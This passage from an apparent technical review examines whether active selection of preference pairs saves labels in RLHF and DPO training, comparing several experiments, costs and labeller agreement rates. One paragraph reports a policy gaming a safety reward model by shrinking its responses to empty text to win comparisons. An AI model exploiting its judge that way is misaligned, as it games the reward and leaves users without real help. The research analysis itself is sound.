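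Greedy sampling does the opposite: it saves computation but may need more labels. Wu and colleagues point out that, in the offline setting too, it avoids the demanding optimisation problems that pessimistic methods solve at every step. But its online bound on the number of labels includes the factor e^(1/β), whereas for SpannerSampling that factor appears at most in the number of samples.

Counting samples also measures running time only roughly. It works fairly well for SpannerSampling, because everything else the algorithm does is regression and matrix arithmetic. It works less well for policies trained by gradient steps, since the steps can be the bottleneck. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts both samples and steps. It constructs a problem in which the starting model already gives the best response at least one time in six, but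 REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε. As the average reward rises, the probability of the best response falls almost to zero, and the training signal for it disappears. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to keep that probability from falling.

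Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but regularly replace the reference policy with the latest one. For a version of PPO and linear softmax policies whose features and weights have length at most 1, this reduces the requirement to about Cd/ε³ samples and C/ε³ gradient steps, where C is now the average number of draws from the starting model needed to see a best response. With C = 148, d = 10 features and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 1.5 million samples, a millionth of SpannerSampling's number, and 148,000 steps. The two targets differ slightly because Huang and colleagues measure the final reward without a KL penalty.

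However, this method needs a label for every sample, so it requires 1.5 million labels, while SpannerSampling requires 10,000. The theorem also assumes that each label is the exact reward, which a proof checker might provide but a person wouldn't. Using 150 times as many labels to draw a million times fewer samples may be worthwhile if a program supplies the labels, but if people supply them, the extra labels could easily cost more than the computation they save.

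## How much labelling has active selection saved in language model training?

Reported savings in labels from active selection range from none to tenfold, and nearly all the labels in these experiments came from other models. The best-known tenfold saving comes from a comparison of two systems that differ in more than how they choose pairs. Active selection had no advantage over random selection in the test that covered the most judges.

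A saving in labels is the horizontal distance between two learning curves, so a small improvement can look like a large saving when the baseline's curve is flat. Suppose random selection gains half a percentage point of win rate each time the number of labels doubles. An active method that is two points better then appears to reduce the labels needed by a factor of 16.

### The first attempts

Christiano and colleagues (2017), working on Atari games and simulated robots, had people compare the pairs on which a small ensemble of reward models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than random selection. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried ensembles on language models and found no advantage over random selection. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. They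 suspected that the members were too similar because all came from the same pretrained model.

Later work tries to keep the members' predictions different by using an *epistemic neural network*, a model built to represent its own uncertainty. For rewards, this is usually one language model with many small networks, called heads, on top. In Asghari and colleagues' version, each member sums the outputs of a trainable head and a second head whose random weights never change. Training adjusts the trainable head to compensate for the random one on responses like those already labelled. It doesn't do this for unfamiliar responses, so the members disagree on them.

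A similar ensemble produced the first large saving. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write 100 responses to each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and an algorithm picked two to compare. The labeller was a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human labels. The best selection rule, double Thompson sampling, draws one of the ensemble's ten heads at random and takes the response it scores highest. It then draws heads again until one scores a different response highest, so both responses have some chance of being the best. This rule reached the same win rate with about a tenth as many labels as the 30,000 that random pairs needed.

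The ensemble seems to have been essential. The best rule without one, which favoured responses with high estimated rewards, did much worse than double Thompson sampling. But infomax, which used the ensemble to pick the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across the heads, also fell behind after starting well. Dwaracherla and colleagues think it used labels on responses that were already known to be poor.

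This experiment is a good test of pair selection alone, because Gemini Nano itself never changed. The researchers measured the win rate by letting the reward model pick the best of 100 new responses. However, the learning curves had flattened, which inflates the ratio. Each reward model also trained only on its latest 3,200 labels, so after 30,000 random comparisons the passive learner had dropped almost 90% of them. It might have needed fewer if it had kept them all.

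Muldrew and colleagues proposed a selection rule for DPO in the same year, and several later experiments use it as a baseline. The rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, which means the policy gives its own responses low probability on average. Among these, it picks the response pairs with the largest difference in the rewards implied by DPO. They reported faster learning than with random selection.

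### Half the labels, with pseudo-labels for the rest

Ji and colleagues reported that ADPO, their adaptation of APPO for language models, needs about half as many labels as DPO. Instead of using the matrix Σ, ADPO requests a label when the gap between the implied rewards of a pair's two responses is below a threshold, usually 1.5. If the gap is larger, the model trains on its own prediction, called a *pseudo-label*, as though a labeller had given it.

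They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the 62,000 pairs that its developers had used, with labels from a GPT model. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks and the separate scores for two of them: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Training | Labels | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
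| None on preferences | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 | 28.81 |
| ADPO with a threshold of 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |

ADPO got a higher average than DPO with half the labels, but DPO gained little from the second half. It had made 96% of its total improvement by 35,700 labels. ADPO's lead also comes entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averages 0.3 points lower than DPO with all the labels.

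Without pseudo-labels, ADPO averaged 58.4 to 58.5 with between 38,000 and 43,000 selected labels, slightly below what DPO reached with 35,700 unselected ones. This is stronger evidence against the idea that ADPO picks better questions. The improvement therefore seems to come from training on the model's own predictions for the other 30,000 pairs. Ji and colleagues didn't test pseudo-labels combined with labels for randomly chosen pairs, which would show whether the selection contributed anything.

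Pseudo-labels can also lower a model's scores. With the lowest threshold, ADPO requested only 16,000 labels, and its maths score fell well below that of the model before any preference training. The scores are reported without error ranges, so differences of a tenth of a point may be due to chance.

### Newer rules for choosing pairs

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, borrow a measure from finance that divides an investment's average return by its volatility. Before a pair is labelled, its DPO update can take only two forms, one for each possible label. Their score is the average size of these two updates divided by the standard deviation. One version treats the two labels as equally likely, and another weights them by the policy's predicted probabilities.

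If g is the estimated reward gap, the two scores simplify to

1 / tanh(|g|/2) and 1 / sinh(|g|/2).

The values of both formulas fall steadily as the estimated gap grows, so the two versions rank any set of pairs in the same order, from the smallest gap to the largest. The method is therefore another form of uncertainty sampling. Belakaria and colleagues found that the versions performed about equally well and suggested that the predicted probabilities might not be needed. A simpler explanation is that both versions select the same pairs.

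Belakaria and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that used labels from people. The pairs came from Anthropic's data and from Reddit discussions in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. At each step, the algorithm scored 384 random pairs and trained on the best 64, up to a total of 28,672. The policies were GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o compared their responses with the ones people had preferred in the dataset, and active selection improved the win rate by up to 5% over training on the same number of random pairs. They don't say how many more random pairs would have been needed to match that win rate.

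This looks inconsistent with Zhao and Jun's simulation, in which always picking the smallest estimated gap did worse than random selection. The fresh random draw at each step probably helps by preventing the rule from repeatedly picking the same few near-ties. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, recommend choosing pairs that have moderate reward gaps and cover a wide range of responses.

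*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the design matrix Σ to real language models. Its features are the gradient of a response's implied reward, compressed to 8,192 numbers. The gradient describes how a small change in each of the policy's weights would change that reward. The method then picks the most uncertain pair, as greedy G-optimal design does, and updates Σ after each pick.

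Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO by training Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B to summarise Reddit posts and to answer questions at length. In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the selection rule chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for a public reward model to label. The same kind of reward model judged the results. ActiveDPO generally earned a higher reward than random selection with the same number of labels, though on summaries by Llama-2 its lead had disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues don't convert the difference into labels saved. ActiveDPO also beat the method of Das and colleagues, but that comparison is uneven because the older method kept using responses from the initial model.

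Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues think large predicted gaps indicate serious mistakes only early in training, when the estimates are still poor.

They also tested whether a good set of comparisons for one model is good for another. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different halves of a dataset, then trained each copy on the same three sets of preferences. The set that gave one copy its best win rate gave the other its worst. If this is common, actively chosen labels may lose some of their value when a developer moves to a new model.

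In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways to choose pairs from a much more varied pool. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families each answered every prompt, and a large language model supplied the labels, which were used to train both reward models and policies. Their own two rules favour pairs with a large gap in estimated reward, but use an ensemble to allow for uncertainty. One rule draws two random estimates of the rewards and pairs the best response under the first with the worst under the second. They report that their pipeline can match or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

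One rule in the comparison uses no labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Melikidze and colleagues found that this works for DPO but not for training reward models. When the pool contains models of such different strengths, much of what a model learns from DPO may come from the contrast between strong and weak responses, which needs no labeller. A saving measured on such a pool may therefore not apply when all the responses come from the policy itself.

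### Ten times fewer labels, but than what?

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. Their own system, from Google DeepMind, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the prompts covered writing, coding, maths and other common uses. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied the labels. It converted its scores into Bradley–Terry probabilities and sampled each label from them. The same model calculated the win rates used to compare the systems, on 1,000 new prompts.

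The system repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, a 100-member ensemble predicts the outcome of all 120 possible comparisons. The algorithm requests a label for the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the members.
3. The reward model and the ensemble train on the 64 new labels.
4. The policy trains on the labelled pairs and on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses, including responses to 64 further prompts that no one labels.

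Asghari and colleagues call this information-directed exploration, but the second step uses infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment. Infomax may work better here because the policy improves during training, so fewer labels are wasted on poor responses.

One of their examples shows how random selection can waste labels. The prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods expresses a positive or negative sentiment. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and labelling it would add no useful information. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", and labelling it would show which reading the labeller prefers.

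The system also includes a change unrelated to choosing pairs. The basic update pushes a response's probability up or down in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is its predicted chance of beating the other response in the pair. The worse response is therefore pushed down as strongly as the better one is pushed up. Asghari and colleagues found that online training of this kind improves the model for a while, but then performance collapses. They prevent this by adding a small positive number, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to the signal for both responses. They don't explain in detail why it works. A plausible reason is that pushing a response down moves its probability to other text, possibly text that the policy has never sampled, and the nudge keeps more probability on responses that the reward model has scored.

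The experiment has three baselines. Offline RLHF trains the reward model and the policy once. Periodic RLHF retrains both after every 25,600 labels, using new responses from the latest policy. Online RLHF updates after every 64 labels and includes the nudge, but it picks two of the 16 responses at random.

The tenfold figure compares the full system with offline RLHF. By 20,000 labels, the full system has updated its policy about 300 times using new labels, while the offline labels are all for responses from the initial policy. Periodic RLHF is no stronger a baseline at that point, because it hasn't retrained yet.

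Online RLHF is the right baseline for measuring what choosing pairs adds. The learning curves show that updating during training gives a large improvement over offline RLHF, and that active selection improves on it further. At any given win rate, the two savings multiply. For example, if online RLHF needed 50,000 labels to match the active system's 20,000, choosing pairs would save a factor of 2.5 and online training the remaining factor of 4. Asghari and colleagues call both gains enormous but give a number only for the combined saving.

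Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of active selection. The active system's reward model has a larger head than online RLHF's, though a larger head reportedly didn't help the other methods. If the active system trains its policy on the labelled pairs, as online RLHF does, then its choice of pairs changes the policy's training data as well as how informative the labels are.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

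Asghari and colleagues also project that their system would need only a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion. They didn't train on either number. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The constant b determines how fast the remaining losses shrink, and a larger b makes the saving grow with the number of labels. For the saving to rise from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the active system as for offline RLHF. If it were 1.9 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 340.

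The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the largest measured dataset. It also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline RLHF levels off below the active system's performance, no number of offline labels can match that system, and the ratio becomes infinite. So a huge ratio could mainly reflect a plateau in offline training.

### A test that random selection passes

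In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues compared active with random selection in online DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's data and on general instructions from UltraFeedback. Their settings imply about 10,000 labels per run, and they ran each combination three times. The only active rule they tested was Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule.

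They deliberately chose judges of different quality to supply the labels and measure the win rates. The judges were DeBERTa, a small, older reward model; Skywork, a strong recent one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers also measured how training changed the policy's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of general ability. The table shows some of the 27 combinations, with win rates against the reference policy and changes in accuracy in percentage points.

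| Task, judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
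| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit, but their results are somewhat worse for active selection than that. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With labels from the full GPT-5, the policy trained with active selection was no better than the reference policy.

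The win rates can be misleading. When Gemma-2B trained on labels from Beaver, the average length of its responses in one set of 16 fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%. Beaver apparently scored an empty response as safer than a real one. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about a presidential election.

Active selection's one apparent advantage was that Gemma-2B kept its general ability on the harmlessness task. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rule may prevent collapses in fragile models, but the evidence is thin. For Gemma-2B with Beaver, random selection lost 9.6 points on average with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with one of the three runs losing about 28 points and the other two losing nothing. On UltraFeedback, active selection also lost more than 9 points on average with Llama-3.2-3B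 under DeBERTa, and with both Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B under Skywork.

The rule was also slow. A cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds it took with random selection.

### Why do the two experiments disagree?

Different baselines explain part of the disagreement. Asghari and colleagues' factor of ten includes the benefit of online training, which both methods have in Oh and colleagues' experiment. But when random selection is also trained online, Asghari and colleagues report a large improvement over it, while Oh and colleagues found none.

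The selection rule is the most likely reason for the rest, because Muldrew and colleagues' rule doesn't measure uncertainty about the rewards. High entropy means the policy can write many different responses, but it may already predict correctly which of them people prefer. A large predicted gap, if anything, suggests that it does. In the 2024 experiment with Gemini Nano, rules that used only one estimate of the reward also did much worse than the best ensemble rule. Lin and colleagues' results support the same explanation, because Muldrew and colleagues' rule lost to random selection on Llama-2, while a rule based on uncertainty generally did better in the same setup.

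The two rules also differ in which prompts they label. Asghari and colleagues request one label for every prompt and choose only the responses. Muldrew and colleagues drop prompts with low entropy, so their labels cover a narrower range of questions. Hou and colleagues found that new questions help a reward model more than extra solutions to old ones, so the narrower range could cancel out some of the benefit of choosing better pairs.

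DPO could also be part of the explanation. A separate reward model can use what it learns from one label to score thousands of new responses for the policy to train on, whereas online DPO trains the policy only on the labelled pair. A comparison between two mediocre responses may therefore teach a reward model a lot about what people value, but give DPO only a mediocre response to imitate. When Asghari et al. updated the policy without a reward model, they got only a modest improvement over offline RLHF. But DPO can't be the whole explanation, because Lin et al. and Belakaria et al. both found some benefit from active selection with DPO.

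Differences in the number of labels explain less. Oh and colleagues used 10,000 labels in their runs, which is within a factor of two of the number at which Asghari and colleagues report their tenfold saving. Lin and colleagues saw an advantage while adding only 50 labels per round.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models have already learned most of what they need, so almost any varied set of comparisons is enough to adjust their behaviour. This explanation fits their UltraFeedback runs with GPT-5, where random selection raised the win rate only from 50% to 55%. A selection rule can't save many labels if there is so little to learn. The explanation fits the Gemma results less well, since that policy kept improving with more labels, even under offline training.

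### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would try each of three selection rules (random selection, Muldrew and colleagues' rule, and ensemble disagreement) with each of two training methods (online training with a separate reward model, and online DPO). Every run would start from the same policy and use the same labeller. An ensemble can choose pairs for DPO too, because it needs only the labels DPO already collects.

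Every combination should draw 16 responses per prompt and label one pair for each prompt, so that the rules all treat prompts the same way. The number of labels should range from about 1,000 to 100,000. A second judge and a test of general ability would reveal policies that only exploit the first judge. Three runs per combination are too few when one collapsed run can change the average by 10 points.

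| Main reason for the disagreement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The offline baseline | With a separate reward model, ensemble disagreement saves few labels compared with random selection |
| The measure of uncertainty | Ensemble disagreement saves labels with both training methods, and Muldrew and colleagues' rule with neither |
| DPO | Ensemble disagreement saves labels only with a separate reward model |
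| The number of labels | Ensemble disagreement saves labels only in the larger runs, with either training method |

Asghari and colleagues could check the first row without training anything new, by reporting how many labels online RLHF with random pairs needed to reach the win rate that their full system reached with 20,000.

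## What does active selection cost to run in practice?

In each labelling round, an active learner generates extra responses, scores possible pairs, chooses a batch to label, waits for the labels and refits its model. Most of these steps cost far less than a human label, but they can easily cost more than a label from another AI model.

### Writing spare responses

A passive learner needs two responses for each label. ActiveDPO, the method of Lin and colleagues, generates 3,000 responses to choose 50 pairs, which is 60 responses per label, or 58 more than a passive learner needs. If, for illustration, a response has 500 tokens and generating a million tokens costs $0.20, each response costs $0.0001 and the extra 58 add about $0.006 to the cost of a label. The exponential computation in Foster and colleagues' lower bounds isn't needed here, because ActiveDPO chooses only among responses the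 model already generates.

Some systems would generate the extra responses even without active selection. Asghari and colleagues' online baseline samples as many responses per prompt as their active system because its policy also trains on some of the responses outside the labelled pair, which it picks at random. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar practice for training a commercial model, with 16 responses per prompt and a reward model used to form the pair. For a developer who already works this way, active selection adds only the computation needed to score the candidates.

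Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, reduce the compute used for generation by choosing prompts before generating responses. Earlier methods generated responses to every prompt and then discarded most of the pairs, which reduced compute for training but not for generation. Their system, DOTA, looks for pairs that would change the policy most, as measured by the size of the gradient. Calculating this exactly requires both the policy and the reference policy. The two stay close in online training, so DOTA estimates the gradient's size using only the probabilities that the current policy gives the two responses.

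On models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA reduced computation about threefold without lowering performance across 13 tasks. A reward model supplied the labels, so DOTA saved no human effort. The computational saving may be hard to transfer to human labels, because DOTA scores pairs whose better response is already known. A reward model provides that information almost for free, but a developer would have to pay people for it.

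### Scoring the candidates

Asghari and colleagues use 100 small heads that share one 9-billion-parameter network, which processes each response only once. If each head has half a million parameters, all 100 add only 0.6% to the shared network's size, whereas 100 separate 9-billion-parameter models would have 900 billion parameters. Predicting the outcomes of all 120 pairs also takes little compute, because each head scores the 16 responses once and then subtracts one score from the other for each pair. The drawback is that the heads' predictions can't differ because of a quality that the shared network doesn't represent.

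ActiveDPO needs a gradient for every candidate response, which takes a backward pass through the language model as well as a forward one. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so Lin and colleagues shrink it in two steps. First, they use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model and cuts the gradient to 1–2% of its full size, or at least 70 million numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. Then they multiply it by a random matrix to compress it to 8,192 numbers. This random projection approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, which determine the uncertainty about each pair.

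At two bytes per number, the projection reduces the storage for 3,000 responses from 420 gigabytes to about 50 megabytes. Performance fell when Lin and colleagues used fewer than 8,192 numbers and didn't improve when they used more. With n candidates, k LoRA parameters and d numbers after projection, they put the selection cost at about

nkd + nd² + d³

operations per round. The first term, for the projection, looks the largest, but graphics processors (GPUs) multiply matrices so fast that the passes through the language model take most of the time. If each gradient costs three times as much as writing the response, which is probably an overestimate, the gradients add $0.018 per label.

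### Updating Σ without inverting it

The d³ term comes from inverting Σ. An algorithm needs to do this only once, because a new comparison changes Σ by a single product zzᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly:

(Σ + zzᵀ)⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ − (Σ⁻¹z)(Σ⁻¹z)ᵀ / (1 + zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

This takes about d² operations instead of d³, which is 8,192 times fewer for ActiveDPO's features. The same formula also updates the uncertainty about every other pair. If u is the feature difference of another pair, its squared uncertainty falls by

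(uᵀΣ⁻¹z)² / (1 + zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

In the example with nine comparisons about accuracy and one about brevity, asking about the South African pair lowers the squared uncertainty about brevity by 1/2.11, or about 0.47, from 1 to 0.53. The uncertainty is the square root of 0.53, or 0.73, which matches the value found earlier by inverting the matrix.

The shortcut doesn't work for the Fisher information matrix if the algorithm recalculates p(1 − p) for every old comparison after each refit, because every term in the sum then changes. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use Σ for this reason.

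### Filling a batch without near-duplicates

Lin and colleagues calculate gradients once per batch of 50 labels, which reduces the average from 3,000 gradients per label to 60. But choosing the 50 most uncertain pairs can fill a batch with near-duplicates. If a pool has 100 near-copies of one pair, each with uncertainty 1, and an unrelated pair with uncertainty 0.8, the whole batch will be near-copies.

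ActiveDPO avoids this repetition because it updates Σ after each pick. Once it picks the first copy, the uncertainty about the other copies falls to 0.71, so it picks the unrelated pair next. D-optimal design has the same effect, and the Stanford course slides recommend it for batches. An ensemble has no matrix like Σ, and its disagreement changes only when it trains on new answers. Asghari and colleagues limit repetition by asking only one question per prompt.

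Planning a whole design at once is harder, especially if labellers rank several responses. A hundred responses make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 17 trillion lists of ten. The Frank–Wolfe method starts with any division of the labels among the lists. At each step, it finds the list whose pairs have the largest total squared uncertainty and shifts some of the labels to it. Each step adds at most one list to the plan, but finding that list requires checking every possible list.

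The method in *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) checks only a random sample of R lists at each step. It calculates the uncertainty about every pair once, then adds up the relevant values for each list. With N responses, d features and lists of length K, a step takes about N²d² + RK² operations, ignoring smaller terms. A low-rank version of the Sherman–Morrison formula avoids a d³ term.

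Running the selection for 1,000 steps on the 161,700 triples of answers to one question took 1,647 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. About 100 steps, or 165 seconds, usually gave similar results. That is about a sixth of a second per ranking for 1,000 rankings, the largest number in that experiment. Clustering the lists to find a varied selection was less practical because one common method needed terabytes of memory on a larger dataset.

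The guarantee for random sampling is weak because it rests on the assumption that a step makes no progress whenever the sample misses the best list. With a sample of 100,000 from the 17 trillion possible lists of ten, the bound on the number of steps is 170 million times as high as for a full search. Thekumparampil and colleagues saw no such slowdown. On existing rankings from two search datasets, their design also produced a better order than randomly chosen lists did.

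### Refitting after the answers arrive

The usual way to update a reward model is to refit it to all the labels collected so far. With one new label per round, round t takes about t log t gradient calculations, because each pass covers t labels and an accurate fit takes about log t passes. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, replace this with an update that takes the same time in every round and doesn't store old labels. For a linear reward model with weights θ, the update is

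θ_new = θ − η · H⁻¹ · (p − y) · z,

followed by a correction if the weights leave their allowed range. Here p is the predicted probability that the first response wins, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and η is a fixed step size. H is a running estimate of the Fisher information matrix. A surprising answer moves the weights further than an expected one, and they move most easily in directions that earlier comparisons hardly tested.

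The method works because the total loss on many past labels is close to a quadratic function near its minimum, so the current weights and H are enough to summarise it. The algorithm adds each comparison to H with the p(1 − p) estimated at the time and never revises that value, which makes the Sherman–Morrison formula usable again. The active version needs about d²/(κε²) labels, the same bound Das and colleagues prove with full refitting.

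The one-pass method saves more work the more often the learner would otherwise refit. With 6,400 labels, a learner that refits after every label processes about 20 million labels in total, even if each refit takes only one pass over the labels collected so far. Refitting after every 64 labels reduces this to 323,000, and refitting after each of six equal batches reduces it to 22,400. The one-pass method processes 6,400.

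Li and colleagues tested active selection by training reward models on 6,400 pairs from UltraFeedback, using the dataset's existing labels. The table gives the models' accuracy on other pairs and the total training time.

| Model and selection | Accuracy, usual fit | Time, usual fit | Accuracy, one-pass | Time, one-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, random | 69.5% | 4,876 s | 69.0% | 1,456 s |
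| Llama-3-8B, active | 69.8% | 4,982 s | 70.4% | 1,489 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 67.4% | 4,653 s | 66.8% | 1,312 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, active | 67.3% | 4,701 s | 67.1% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method was more than three times as fast. Active selection added only 1–2% to the training time, or at most 0.017 seconds per label. This excludes the time needed to generate responses, because they already existed. Active selection also had little effect on accuracy, which changed by between −0.1 and 1.5 percentage points, with error margins of 0.3 to 0.6 on each figure.

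The theorem doesn't cover the version they ran. That version avoids storing H by approximating it with the curvature of the current loss and a damping term that grows over time, which reduces the computation per update to order d. To select a pair, they take the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, which requires less computation than using the uncertainty about each pair. This rule favours large predicted gaps, which may explain the small benefit.

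Asghari and colleagues also avoid retraining the reward model and policy from scratch at short intervals, because it would take too much computation. For DPO, Yi-Lightning's developers calculated and stored the reference model's log-probabilities before each iteration, so the model didn't take up GPU memory during training.

### Waiting for people

If each comparison takes a person two minutes, collecting 6,400 one at a time takes nearly nine days of nonstop work. Collecting them in batches of 64, with 64 people working in parallel, takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Batches also reduce the cost of hardware that sits idle while people label. At an illustrative $24 an hour for a machine with eight GPUs, each two-minute wait costs $0.80. That wait adds $0.80 to the cost of each label if the algorithm selects one comparison at a time, but only about a cent per label in batches of 64.

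Delays can be much longer in practice. Asghari and colleagues ran roughly 300 updates with a simulated labeller that answered immediately. If labels arrived weekly, as Lambert describes, that many updates would take about six years. To avoid this, a developer would need either much larger batches or labellers available throughout training.

With fixed features, a delay in receiving labels doesn't change the choices of a rule that uses only Σ. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule uses the answers to identify which pairs are settled, so in a large batch it may request many labels for a pair that a few would have settled. In online training, delay hurts both kinds of rule because the policy that wrote the responses is out of date by the time the labels arrive.

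### When do the savings cover the cost?

Suppose random selection needs n labels at a price of c each. Active selection needs n/S labels, where S is the saving factor, and spends an extra e on each. The totals are nc and (n/S)(c + e), so active selection is cheaper when

e/c < S − 1.

The table shows the largest extra cost per label worth paying, using illustrative prices of $0.002 for an AI label and $20 for an expert label.

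| Saving factor, S | AI label at $0.002 | Expert label at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.002 | $20 |
| 10 | $0.018 | $180 |

Generating ActiveDPO's spare responses and computing its gradients costs about $0.024 per label at the earlier prices. Even if ActiveDPO needed only a tenth as many labels, this would cost more than it saved on AI labels, but it is small compared with the price of an expert label. Lin and colleagues justify the extra computation by arguing that human annotation usually costs far more. That is reasonable for human labels, but it doesn't apply to their own data, which a reward model labelled.

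The 20.2-fold slowdown in *Random Is Hard to Beat* overstates the cost for the same reason. It adds 172 seconds per cycle, or $1.15 on the $24-an-hour machine. Even with only one expert label bought per cycle, a saving factor S of 1.06 would cover that cost. With AI labels and an S of 2, covering it would take more than 570 labels per cycle. But if active selection saves no labels, as in most of that experiment, S is at most 1 and the extra computation isn't worth paying for at any label price.

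The rule leaves out some costs. If both methods also spend b per label on ordinary generation and training, the condition becomes e < (S − 1)(c + b), which makes active selection more attractive when labels are cheap. Fixed costs make it less attractive. Halving an order of 2,000 expert labels saves $20,000, but $15,000 of engineering time to build the system would use up most of that.

The saving factor S and the extra cost must also be measured against the same baseline. For example, a developer who takes S = 10 from Asghari and colleagues' comparison with offline RLHF has to include the cost of frequent policy updates and of waiting for labels between them. Developers also don't know S in advance. Measuring it takes a second run with random selection, and if active selection halves the number of labels, the two runs together need 50% more labels than random selection alone.

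## What changes when real people answer the questions?

Most of the savings reported for language models came from simulated labellers, which don't tire or lose concentration. Experiments with human labels usually take them from a stored dataset, so people labelled the pairs before the algorithm picked any. Anthropic's dataset, a common choice, probably also lacks many of the hardest pairs, because Bai and colleagues dropped those with the weakest preferences.

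A count of comparisons doesn't reflect how long each answer takes. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) instead gives its algorithm a time budget and deducts the time a person takes to answer each question. This is closer to what a developer pays for when labellers earn an hourly wage.

### How often do people agree?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of several questions from their own ChatGPT history, where only one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the pairs. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. Those rates come from only 46 and 29 pairs, so the difference could be chance.

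If people prefer the first response with probability p, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For each measured agreement rate, the table gives the value of p that would produce it if p were the same for every pair.

| Whose answers | What they compared | Agreement | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | Chatbot replies | About 63% | 75% |
| The same people, three days apart | Replies with and without personal information | 68% | 80% |
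| OpenAI's researchers | Summaries | 73% | 84% |
| OpenAI's labellers and researchers | Summaries | 77% | 87% |

These rates are consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts p = 80% for a reward gap of 1.4. The earlier formulas for the number of labels account for this kind of noise but not for careless answers.

### What careless answers cost

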